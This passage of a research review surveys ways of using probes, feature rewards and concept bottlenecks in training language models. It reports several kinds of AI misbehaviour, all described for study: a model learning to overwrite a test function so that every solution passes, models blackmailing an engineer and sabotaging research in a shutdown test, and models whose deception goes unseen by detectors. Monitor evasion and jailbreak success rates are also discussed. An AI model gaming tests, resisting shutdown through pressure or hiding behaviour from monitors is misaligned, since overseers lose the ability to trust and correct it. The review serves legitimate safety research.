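| Ten probes, averaged | 15% | 0.992 |

The text classifier reduced toxicity slightly more, which is unsurprising because a classifier of the same kind measured the result. The last column shows that toxicity became harder to read from the activations after training on the text classifier's choices than after training on the probes' choices. Each condition ran only once, so the ranking could change, but the result is a reason not to assume that interpretability tools will work as well after training on outputs.

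### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) used the frozen-copy design to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. They call their method reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR). They applied it to the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma-3-12B-IT, using questions that call for long factual answers on subjects such as history, medicine and law.

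Gemini 2.5 Pro first picked out the factual claims in Gemma's answers and used web searches to label which were false. The researchers then trained two probes to reproduce these expensive labels, one that locates claims and one that estimates how likely each is to be false.

When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma gets a separate prompt asking whether it wants to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a short passage doing so. Two more probes grade these passages, one for retractions and one for corrections. They too learned from Gemini's labels. The reward is a product:

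reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original Gemma gives each correction written ratings for legibility and relevance. The reward is the product of these two ratings and the probe score, so a correction with scores of 1, 0.9 and 0.8 receives 0.72, while an unreadable one receives almost nothing, however high its probe score.

After 360 training steps, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of every 100 that the original model would have made, about 10 disappeared because the trained model made fewer to begin with, 35 because inserting corrections into an answer made the rest of it more accurate, and 13 because the model fixed or withdrew the false claim.

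The 58% reduction in hallucinations is for the trained model working together with its probes. At test time, the system used the probes to find suspicious claims, sampled 32 possible responses to each, and used the probes again to pick the best. The trained model on its own made only 10% fewer hallucinations. The untrained model also improved by about 31% when it had the claim-finding probes and could insert corrections, so training accounts for less than half of the 58%.

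On its own, the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so the improvement did not come from saying less. Its scores on ten standard tests were mostly unchanged, though its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, and the researchers estimate that having Gemini check everything would have cost about $344,000.

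### Did the probes still work?

Prasad and colleagues tested the reward probes on the trained model's own activations instead of the frozen copy's. The probes were just as good at choosing successful corrections, although this check used a single training run. Goodfire concludes that changing the model's behaviour was far easier than changing its representations, and says this is because gradients cannot pass through a probe on a frozen copy. But ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't pass gradients through the reward either, so the added benefit of the frozen copy is protection against drift in the trained model's activations.

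The two claim-finding probes also remained useful. Of the claims they flagged in the trained model's answers, 85–88% were false, but they caught only 56–61% of the false claims. Training did not optimise directly against these probes, so their results are weaker evidence of what happens to a probe when training does.

Comparing the two sets of activations shows that the representations stayed stable, but not whether the model learned to write corrections that score well without being right. Gemini also found fewer hallucinations when it checked claims on the web, which is evidence that the model did not learn this. Because Gemini had supplied the probes' training labels, it and the probes could make the same mistakes, so the researchers checked samples by hand.

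Another of their results bears on whether activations hold more information than the text does. They generated 256 possible responses to each hallucination and chose the best either with the probes or by asking Gemma to rate its own responses from 1 to 10. The probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Prasad and colleagues take this to mean that Gemma represents the quality of a correction but can't express it when asked. That may be right, but the probes were trained on Gemini's labels and Gemma's written ratings were not, so a text classifier trained on the same labels would be a fairer comparison.

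### A coding task with a loophole

In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) built a benchmark for stopping reward hacking. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems and rewarded solutions that passed a set of tests. The prompt included the name of the function that ran the tests, but not the fact that the model could define a function with the same name, which would replace the real one and let any solution pass.

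Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit this loophole in 0.09% of its answers. After 80 to 100 training steps, it did so regularly. By the end of training, it hacked 79% of the evaluation problems, and in another 14% it replaced the tests even though its solution was correct. Nobody had told it to cheat or shown it how, which makes this a better model of accidental reward hacking than experiments that deliberately train the behaviour.

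The researchers then tried several monitors, including a linear probe, an exact check of whether the model had hacked, and versions of that check with some verdicts deliberately flipped. When a monitor flagged an answer, they either subtracted a penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution or removed the answer from the training batch.

| Monitor, used as a penalty | Accuracy during training | Hacking after training |
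|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79% |
| Exact check | 100% | about 0% |
| Exact check with flipped verdicts | 90% | 15% |
| Linear probe | 80% | 0% |

The probe did better than a more accurate monitor. Wong, Engels and Nanda suggest that the probe might detect early signs of hacking. A simpler explanation may be that accuracy counts false alarms and missed hacks equally, whereas a hack earns the full reward only if it is missed. If 20 of 200 answers are hacks, a probe that flags all 20, along with 40 honest answers, is 80% accurate. A check that gets a random tenth of each group wrong is 90% accurate but misses two hacks.

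A monitor based on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 fits this explanation. It was only about 50% accurate during training, but it caught 85–95% of the hacks, and using it as a penalty still gave some protection. False alarms did harm in a different way, since models trained with less accurate monitors became worse at programming.

The probe and the 90% check were compared using three training runs each, and the 15% average comes from a single run in which hacking rose sharply. Removing flagged answers from the batch was less reliable than penalising them. With the probe, one of those three runs ended in hacking.

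Qwen3-4B is small and wrote no reasoning before its answers. The exact check also worked at least as well as the probe, so nobody would need a probe for this loophole. The loophole is useful in the experiment as a stand-in for cases where no exact check exists.

### Good readings that made bad rewards

A probe can be very accurate and still fail as a reward. In a Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to combine a few numbers into a target number. A probe on the model's activations distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones with an AUC of 0.98.

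Using the probe only to pick the best of 16 attempts raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. But when Yeung and Ramaswamy used the probe's score as the reward, accuracy fell by 25 percentage points for one starting model and 22 for another. The probe had also learned stylistic features that tended to accompany correct answers.

They also tried multiplying the probe's score by the output of an exact checker, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a readable but wrong one. A wrong answer with a probe score of 0.99 then gets a reward of 0.099, while a correct one with a score of 0.6 gets 0.6. The collapse did not happen again, but the small gain in accuracy over ordinary training was not statistically significant.

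A student project on one arithmetic task with a half-billion-parameter model can't establish a general rule, but its result is consistent with a difference between the larger studies. Wong, Engels and Nanda kept the real test results in the reward and used the probe only to subtract from it. Prasad and colleagues multiplied their probe scores by two other ratings. The study that relied on probes alone had to keep refitting them.

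Sparse autoencoder features have failed in a similar way in robotics. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) used features from Octo-Base, a model that controls a simulated robot arm, to score possible sequences of movements. The features varied sensibly with the task and its stages, and movements with high scores were easy to find. Choosing those movements led to success in one of four episodes, no better than choosing at random, while the unmodified model succeeded in all four. The study covered very few episodes and selected movements without training the model, but it shows that people can optimise an interpretable feature without getting any closer to the goal.

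In other cases the reading is accurate but unnecessary. In an informal experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, the model learned to exploit a planted bug by copying a wrong answer from the prompt. A probe detected this almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998, but comparing the model's answer with the number in the prompt detected it perfectly without using activations. When the experimenter blocked simple copying to encourage a subtler hack, the model learned to do the arithmetic instead. Probes are most useful when cheating is hard to see in the output, but that kind of cheating is also harder to produce in an experiment.

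### The selection argument

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a March 2026 blog post, explains why an imperfect probe might still work as a reward. Reinforcement learning strengthens some of a model's existing behaviors. If the probe is accurate, most attempts that avoid a penalty do so because they are honest, so training mostly strengthens honesty.

The strength of this argument depends on how much the model already cheats. Suppose a model makes 32 attempts at a task, and a probe flags 95% of the cheats and wrongly flags 5% of the honest attempts. If 16 attempts are cheats, the probe misses 0.8 of them on average and leaves 15.2 honest attempts unflagged. Missed cheats then make up 5% (0.8 / 16) of the attempts that training reinforces.

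| Cheats among 32 attempts | Honest and unflagged | Cheating and unflagged | Cheats as a share of unflagged attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.45 | 0.05 | 0.2% |
| 16 | 15.2 | 0.8 | 5% |
| 30 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 44% |

The same probe gives a far worse training signal when the model nearly always cheats, so developers should introduce the penalty early, before cheating becomes common. In the coding benchmark, training with the penalty began when the model cheated in fewer than one in a thousand answers.

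With 16 cheats, the penalty applies to neither the missed cheats nor the unflagged honest attempts. If training makes both more likely by the same factor and eliminates everything the probe flags, the model ends up cheating 5% of the time instead of 50%. But the probe catches none of the remaining cheating, so a developer who used it to check the result would conclude that the model never cheats.

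The calculation also assumes that cheating and honesty earn the same reward when neither is flagged. On hard problems, cheating may pay much better. In the coding benchmark, an honest but wrong solution earned 0.5 for its format, and a hack that escaped the monitor earned 3.5. With a monitor that caught 90% of hacks, the average hack earned

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

so hacking was still better than failing honestly. Wong, Engels and Nanda traced the one failed run with their 90% check to this. Raising the penalty from 3 to 4 would have lowered the average to −0.1, at the cost of punishing false alarms more severely.

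The blog post takes a very different view of putting a probe in the loss. Cheating probably involves much of the network, whereas a linear probe reads one direction, so shifting the activations a little should be easier for gradient descent than removing the behaviour. The results with frozen probes in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* support that prediction, but the results with refitted probes, published six months after the post, do not. The post also concedes that its selection argument would probably fail against a superintelligence actively working out how to defeat the probe.

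*The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) describes training models in a realistic coding environment with a penalty based on a deception detector's reading. Some runs produced honest models, while others produced models whose deception the detector missed.

### Should developers do this at all?

Many people in AI safety think developers should keep interpretability tools out of training. Byrnes quotes two influential statements of this view. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In his words, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called training on such tools "The Most Forbidden Technique". His rule is to train only on a model's final output, because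 developers need the tools to find out when the model is misbehaving.

This rule is based on a comparison with test sets, which researchers keep out of training to measure what a model has really learned. A probe used to train a model gives weaker evidence about that model afterwards, even if its readings look excellent.

Byrnes agrees with both of them about language models. The exception would be if tools could detect every bad thought, which Byrnes considers unlikely. Byrnes defends using internal readings in training only for systems with separate beliefs and desires, and accepts that the defence may fail there too.

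Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind works on interpretability, makes a broader case for research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). All training optimises some stand-in for what developers want, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to allow stand-ins based on behaviour but forbid those based on activations. Some goals may also be easier to specify using a model's internals, such as behaving well for reasons other than thinking someone is watching. Nanda doesn't know whether using such methods on the most advanced models would do more good than harm.

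Nanda expects the risk to depend on what else the model could learn. The probe has to withstand heavy optimization pressure if defeating it is the only way to do well on a task, but if the model can do nearly as well honestly, the probe only has to make cheating less convenient. The experiments are broadly consistent with this. The coding model could earn its reward by solving problems, and Gemma could withdraw a claim it wasn't sure about.

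Nanda also questions how much developers would lose if training made interpretability tools unreliable. The post says that no existing lie detector is trustworthy enough, and that companies' use of interpretability in safety assessments was still experimental. The second point has weakened during 2026, as Anthropic's production monitors now build on tools that translate activations into text. The potential loss grows as developers rely more on such tools to catch misbehaviour.

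Critics who replied to Nanda worried mainly about incentives. One critic expects companies to adopt any method that appears to fix reward hacking unless someone has already proved that it damages detection, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda answered that outside researchers could easily run such tests, and that adding internal readings to a large company's training system would be too much trouble unless the benefit was big. Another commenter estimated that it would take only a few days' work. Someone else in the discussion noted that a conventional reward model is already much like a probe, since it applies a linear layer to a language model's final activations.

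The two sides disagree more about refitted probes than about frozen ones. Nanda worries more about refitting because it pressures the model to stop representing the concept in any form that a probe can read. After training against a frozen probe, a developer can probably fit a new one. Yet in the September experiments, only training with frozen probes failed to change behaviour, and the concepts stayed readable after training with refitted ones. Those experiments covered two concepts in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and longer training or a more capable model could give a different result.

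Goodfire's proposed compromise, to train with some tools and test with others, works only if the two sets of tools fail independently. A natural language autoencoder reads activations differently from a linear probe, so it might stay reliable after a model is trained against a probe. But Nanda lists the effect of probe training on other kinds of interpretability tools among the questions that still need experiments.

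## Teaching concepts through text or architecture

Some developers try to teach a model a concept by changing the text it learns from, or by building the network so that its computation passes through units labeled with human concepts. They don't use the model's activations in the loss or the reward. The text-based methods don't optimize directly against a probe, so developers can reserve their interpretability tools for testing.

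### Training Claude on reasons

In 2025 Anthropic found that models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed the engineer in the shutdown test described earlier. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained Claude out of such behaviour.

They mostly blame Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tool use. When the model had to use tools, it seemed to treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and act like the AIs in such stories. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

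The main experiments averaged the rate of misbehaviour over three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 started at 22%. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted temptation in similar dilemmas lowered the rate only to 15%.

They then generated new responses with an extra instruction, for example to weigh ethical questions carefully and act openly, and deleted the instruction before training. The model still resisted the temptation in every transcript, but it discussed why more often. Training on these responses cut the rate to about 3%.

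In the most efficient dataset, the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI. For example, a user might want to get around a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and the model gives advice. Claude drafted each response and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, in which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues set out how Claude should behave and which considerations matter most.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
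|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, scaled up | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting | – | 19% |

The advice data also did better in a broader automated audit, where the model trained on it had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour. Training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce such behaviour there. Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. After Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on test-like dilemmas, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. The two models differ in many other ways, so the audit of the experimental models is better evidence. Training on dilemmas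 like the test also makes a low score on the test less informative.

### Documents and stories

Before chat training, Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change how the model predicts AIs will behave. They trained base models on synthetic documents about the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on stories about AIs that behave well. The stories included the characters' reasons for their actions, and the researchers did not base them on blackmail or the other tests. They then gave the models a small amount of general chat training.

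With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. These figures cover only the blackmail test, so they are not comparable with the averages above. Adding stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness.

Variety helped in reinforcement learning too. The researchers added descriptions of tools and more varied background instructions to ordinary harmful requests. The model never needed the tools, but its scores on the three tests improved somewhat faster.

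### What the model learned from the reasons

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than only demonstrating the behaviour, and that doing both seems to work best. The comparison between 15% and 3% supports this well, because both datasets showed the model resisting temptation. It does not establish that the model acquired a concept of wrongdoing and acts on it.

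As with COCA's rewritten data, the model may only have learned to write about ethics before acting, with the text then steering the action. After the advice training, the model listed its options in the blackmail test and rejected blackmail as manipulative and a violation of privacy. Making it act without first deliberating in writing would show how much its choice depends on that text. The nineteenfold difference made by the rewriting step is also hard to interpret, because rewriting could have changed the tone and the advice itself as well as the reasons.

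A model trained on documents may learn to recite the constitution without following it. Models that recalled it better also blackmailed less, although the amount of training could have improved both. However, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, which means they had learned facts about a character without fully taking on the role. This gap remained in Opus 4.5.

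None of these experiments examined the model's internals. The closest internal evidence comes from Gurnee and colleagues' J-lens study, in which ablating the related concepts removed most of the benefit of teaching a model to state ethical principles. Repeating that ablation on the advice-trained model would directly test whether its behaviour depends on such concepts.

Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop reward hacking in environments that encourage it, and they experimented mainly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. Seven months later, Lindsey, also at Anthropic, still wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly.

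### AlphaAlign: reasoning without examples

Claude's training data required a capable model to write good reasons. *AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tries to elicit such reasoning through reinforcement learning, without giving the model examples to imitate. A fixed prompt tells the model to assess a request's safety in one marked section and then answer or refuse in another. The developers only have to label each request as harmful or harmless.

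The reward is

harmful request: r_f · F + r_a · R

harmless request: r_f · F − r_a · R + H

F is 1 if the response has the required format, and R is 1 if the answer matches a list of refusal phrases. The weights r_f and r_a are fixed. H is a bonus for answers that a separate reward model rates more helpful than the average response to the same request. If both weights are 1, a correctly formatted refusal of a harmful request earns 2, while an answer to it earns 1. For a harmless request, a refusal earns 0 and an answer earns at least 1.

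The reward doesn't depend on what the model writes in its safety assessment. A model could write nonsense there and still receive the full reward by refusing correctly. Training therefore improves the reasoning only if better reasoning leads to better decisions.

The decisions did improve in fewer than 200 training steps. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the success rate of one automated jailbreak fell from 67.7% to 4.6%, while the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered rose from 88.9% to 91.3%. Fine-tuning on written examples of safety reasoning reduced the jailbreak's success rate to 8.6%, but the model then answered only 74.9% of the harmless requests.

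AlphaAlign's advantage was less clear in Qwen2.5-7B, the largest model tested. Circuit breakers, which use a representation loss, protected that model almost as well against jailbreaks, and with them it answered 98.9% of the harmless requests, compared with 93.1% under AlphaAlign. But circuit breakers blocked fewer of the plainly worded harmful requests. AlphaAlign also lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on school mathematics by 8.3 points, although both Qwen models' scores rose.

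The researchers cite as evidence of deeper alignment that words such as "illegal" became more likely early in a response. This evidence is weak because the prompt instructs the model to discuss safety at that point. Researchers could test whether the model uses the assessment it writes by replacing it with the assessment of a different request and checking whether the decision changes to match.

### Can models that answer safely judge safety?

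AlphaAlign assumes that models already understand safety and only need an incentive to apply that understanding. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, tested whether safety training produces such understanding. It gave models a set of safety rules, a prompt and an answer, and asked them whether the answer was safe.

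The score is F1, which combines precision (how many of the flagged cases were correct) with recall (how many of the true cases the model flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives F1, multiplied by 100, for three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model size | Random guessing | Before safety training | Fine-tuned on safe answers | Reinforcement learning on safe answers | Trained to judge |
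|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 62.4 | 48.4 | 32.2 | 54.7 | 85.9 |
| 8 billion | 63.8 | 71.6 | 59.3 | 64.7 | 89.0 |
| 14 billion | 60.4 | 71.1 | 53.9 | 73.4 | 89.3 |

Fine-tuning on safe answers made all three models worse at judging safety, even though it made their own answers much safer. In the 14-billion-parameter model, it cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 44.4% to 18.4%. A model can therefore behave more safely without getting better at judging safety, as the case for concept-level alignment predicts.

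The models may be able to tell safe answers from unsafe ones despite their low scores. A judge that flags one in five unsafe answers and no safe ones has an F1 of 0.33, well below random guessing, even though it has some ability to separate the two. Safety training may have changed how readily the models flag an answer, much as a badly placed cutoff can make a good probe look useless.

The last column comes from a method called SInternal. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4 writes a critique and a verdict for selected answers. The model then learns to reproduce about 6,000 of these assessments, without training on any safe answers. Claude Sonnet 4 also supplied the correct labels for the table, so some of SInternal's high score may reflect agreement with its teacher.

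The effect on the models' own answers, which a different model judged, is more impressive. The jailbreak success rate for the 14-billion-parameter model fell to 6.8%, compared with 18.4% after fine-tuning on safe answers. Against unfamiliar attacks, the critiques mattered more than the verdicts. One set of these attacks succeeded 19.2% of the time after the full training, 18.8% without the verdicts and 46.8% without the critiques. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that explanations carry over better than demonstrations.

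Part of the improvement came from models checking their answers in their written reasoning. Such checks appeared in 50.4% of responses to attacks, up from 16.0% before training, and nearly every checked response was safe. But the published figures imply that the safe share also rose among responses with no visible check, from about 17% to about 58%, so written checks can't explain the whole gain. The rest might come from an internal judgement of safety or from a simpler habit of refusing, and these experiments don't distinguish the two.

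SInternal alone did little against an attack that plants fake reasoning in favour of complying. The attack still succeeded at least 90% of the time. Adding reinforcement learning reduced its success rate to between 38% and 64%, depending on the model.

### Finding the text that taught a behaviour

Developers who want to improve training text need to know which examples cause harm. An influence function estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example had counted slightly more. Apart from its sign, it is

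influence = g_test · H⁻¹ · g_train

where g_train is the gradient of the loss on the training example, g_test is the gradient of the loss on a test answer, and H describes how the training loss curves as the parameters change. Because g_test usually comes from a single answer, the method often picks out training examples that merely share words with it.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces g_test with the gradient of v·x, the score of an activation x on a concept direction v such as "evil". This ranks examples by how much they would strengthen the concept, rather than how much they would favour one particular answer. When the researchers traced an answer about violent revenge, the standard method identified features for legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence identified features for criminality and historical oppression.

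Concept Influence is as slow as the standard method, taking 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples compared with 1,161. The much-quoted speed gain belongs to two approximations that leave out H:

Projection Difference = v · (x_train − x_own)

Vector Filter = v · x_train

Here x_train comes from the training answer and x_own from the answer the model would have given anyway. Projection Difference took 142 seconds and Vector Filter took 57, about 20 times faster than the full method.

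The shortcuts can rank examples differently. Suppose one training answer scores 4 for "evil" where the model's own answer scores 3, and another scores 2 where the model's own answer scores −1. Vector Filter ranks the first example higher because it uses only the training answer's score. Projection Difference subtracts the score of the model's own answer to estimate how much each example would change the model, so it ranks the second higher, 3 to 1.

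To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models on four datasets that were half harmless and half bad, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked examples, and trained again. A language model then scored the new models' answers for evil, so the test didn't depend on the concept direction. Concept Influence beat the standard method on every dataset. Kowal and colleagues also report that training on a small subset of the most influential insecure code gave an evil score of about 10%, compared with about 1% for training on all of it.

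The shortcuts worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with misaligned opinions and bad medical advice, but were much less reliable otherwise. On mathematics problems with mistaken solutions, Vector Filter sometimes completely failed to find the examples that made the model more evil. A likely reason is that a wrong sum doesn't look evil, so its activation scores low on v even if learning from it has bad effects. Emergent misalignment is worrying because the harmful data can look unrelated to the harm, so this is a serious weakness for safety work.

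Vector Filter did best on a real dataset of conversations. Full fine-tuning raised a base model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score but an evil score of 0.8. This safety difference is small in absolute terms.

### Predicting sets of words

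Another group of methods changes the prediction task. Ordinary training rewards only the token that comes next, so a model gets no credit for predicting "mother" when the text has "mom". Next-concept objectives give credit for any word in a set of words that can replace one another in a sentence. This set is the "concept", and it is much narrower than a concept such as harm.

Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, trained Llama-3-8B to predict synonyms and broader terms for nouns. If T is the set of acceptable words, one version of their loss is the average of −log p(t) over every t in T. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, extended the idea to verbs and adjectives, and used

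−log Σ p(t), summed over all t in T

Suppose the next word in the text is "placed", and the model gives "placed" a probability of 0.3, "put" 0.2 and "attached" 0.1. The ordinary loss is −log 0.3 = 1.20. Iyer and colleagues' loss is 1.71, and it falls only if the alternatives become likely too. The summed loss is −log 0.6 = 0.51, and the model can lower it by making any of the three words more likely.

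Iyer and colleagues report that concept training was better on all seven of their classification tasks, but their results show exceptions. For example, an ordinary baseline had the top score, 87.2%, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. They also trained 32 concept models and only nine baselines, so concept training had more chances to produce the best score by luck.

The evidence from Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani is stronger. They trained nine models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, and included a control with random words in place of synonyms. After concept training, the models' sentence-similarity scores agreed better with people's ratings. They also did better on questions about science and facts, but not on common-sense questions. They became better at predicting nouns, verbs and adjectives, but were slightly worse than ordinarily trained models at predicting text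 overall. Applying the loss to one word per passage worked about as well as applying it to all of them, which suggests that the training makes a general adjustment rather than teaching many separate concepts.

The newest version, *Conceptizer* (Zheng and Shani, 2026), uses a fixed list of 9,061 concepts, one of which groups "safety", "protection" and "security". The method beat its baselines in 26 of 27 comparisons on knowledge and sentiment, and matched them on common sense. But fixed groups can be too broad. In a sentence about sun protection, the loss very slightly raised the probability of "security" because it belongs to the same group, even though an automated judge had rejected it as a substitute.

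Better judgements of similarity are not evidence of safety, because a model that recognises two requests as paraphrases might refuse both or answer both. Harmfulness also isn't a set of interchangeable words, as the earlier requests about a neighbour's tea and a Python process show. The closest thing to a safety test in these studies is Iyer and colleagues' hate speech detection task, which measures recognition rather than behaviour. The best concept model and the best ordinary baseline both scored 90.5% on it.

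### Building named concepts into the network

A concept bottleneck model first scores an input x on a list of named concepts, c = g(x), and then predicts the output from those scores, y = f(c). A bird classifier might score wing colour and beak shape and use them to name the species. If a person corrects a wrong score, the prediction should change accordingly. In principle, the model must use its concepts, because it computes the output only from their scores.

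The scores can also contain information unrelated to the concepts they are named after. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this information leakage, which makes a model harder to interpret and correct. For example, a network could give "has stripes" a score of 0.81 for every tiger and 0.83 for every zebra. The second step could then use that difference to tell the animals apart, even though it has nothing to do with stripes.

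Developers can reduce leakage by rounding every score to yes or no and training the two steps separately, so that the first isn't trained to pass hidden signals to the second. According to *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), this makes leakage much less of a problem but lowers accuracy significantly. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is often necessary because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. For example, if two species differ only in song and the list covers only appearance, a model without leakage can't tell them apart.

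This problem is much worse in language, because predicting text requires grammar, spelling and facts as well as topics. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) notes that harder tasks need more concepts, which raises the risk of leakage. Seventeen yes-or-no units have 131,072 combinations, enough to give every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 its own code.

### Guide Labs' language model

Guide Labs built a concept bottleneck into a language model with 8 billion parameters, which it released in February 2026 with the post *Steerling-8B*. The model's concept module "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts" (*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*). According to Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?*, the model breaks its internal activations down into 33,732 labeled concepts, such as "law" and "medicine", before producing its output.

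Guide Labs' own descriptions suggest that some information does not pass through those labels. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands of further concepts that the company never explicitly trained the model to learn, including British spelling and broken text encoding. People can name these concepts after the model has already begun using them. The company's documentation also lists a small correction term that makes the reconstruction of the activations more accurate, and the information in that term has no concept label.

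Researchers could measure how much this matters by switching off the unnamed concepts and the correction term and testing how well the model still predicts text. If it did nearly as well, the named concepts would be carrying most of the information. Researchers would still need to check for leakage, because a pair of units could encode something unrelated to either label, and 33,732 units form about 569 million possible pairs.

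A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training the units to match labels could make the model look interpretable even though the labelled concepts do not cause its decisions. If the output depends on the units, changing one can change the output whatever its label means. The objection is stronger as a doubt about whether the labels describe what the units represent, since a unit labelled "medicine" could affect the output through other information it carries. The bottleneck also comes after most of the network's layers, so it reveals little about how those layers arrived at the concepts. If a model tells a reassuring lie, for example, the only units active in the bottleneck might be those for friendliness and health.

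In *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), the company proposes using the concepts for safety. It identifies the concepts behind a harmful output, such as instructions for explosive devices, and suppresses them while the model runs. This edit is easy to inspect and undo, but suppressing a topic also affects harmless uses of it, such as questions about explosives in mining. Where harm depends on a combination of facts, as in the earlier medicine example, there might be no single concept to suppress. Steerling-8B was released as a base model, without the usual training to follow instructions, so this approach is hard to compare with the safety methods used on chat models.

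It is uncertain how much capability, if any, the model loses by using the concept module. Guide Labs trained the model on 1.35 trillion tokens and says that it performs "within range" of models trained on two to seven times as much data. That is encouraging, but those models also differ in their data and training methods. Its technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, adds that interpretability and capability improved together as computing power grew a thousandfold. Capability could improve in this way even if the module lowered it by a constant amount at every model size. Training the same network on the same data without the module would measure the difference directly.
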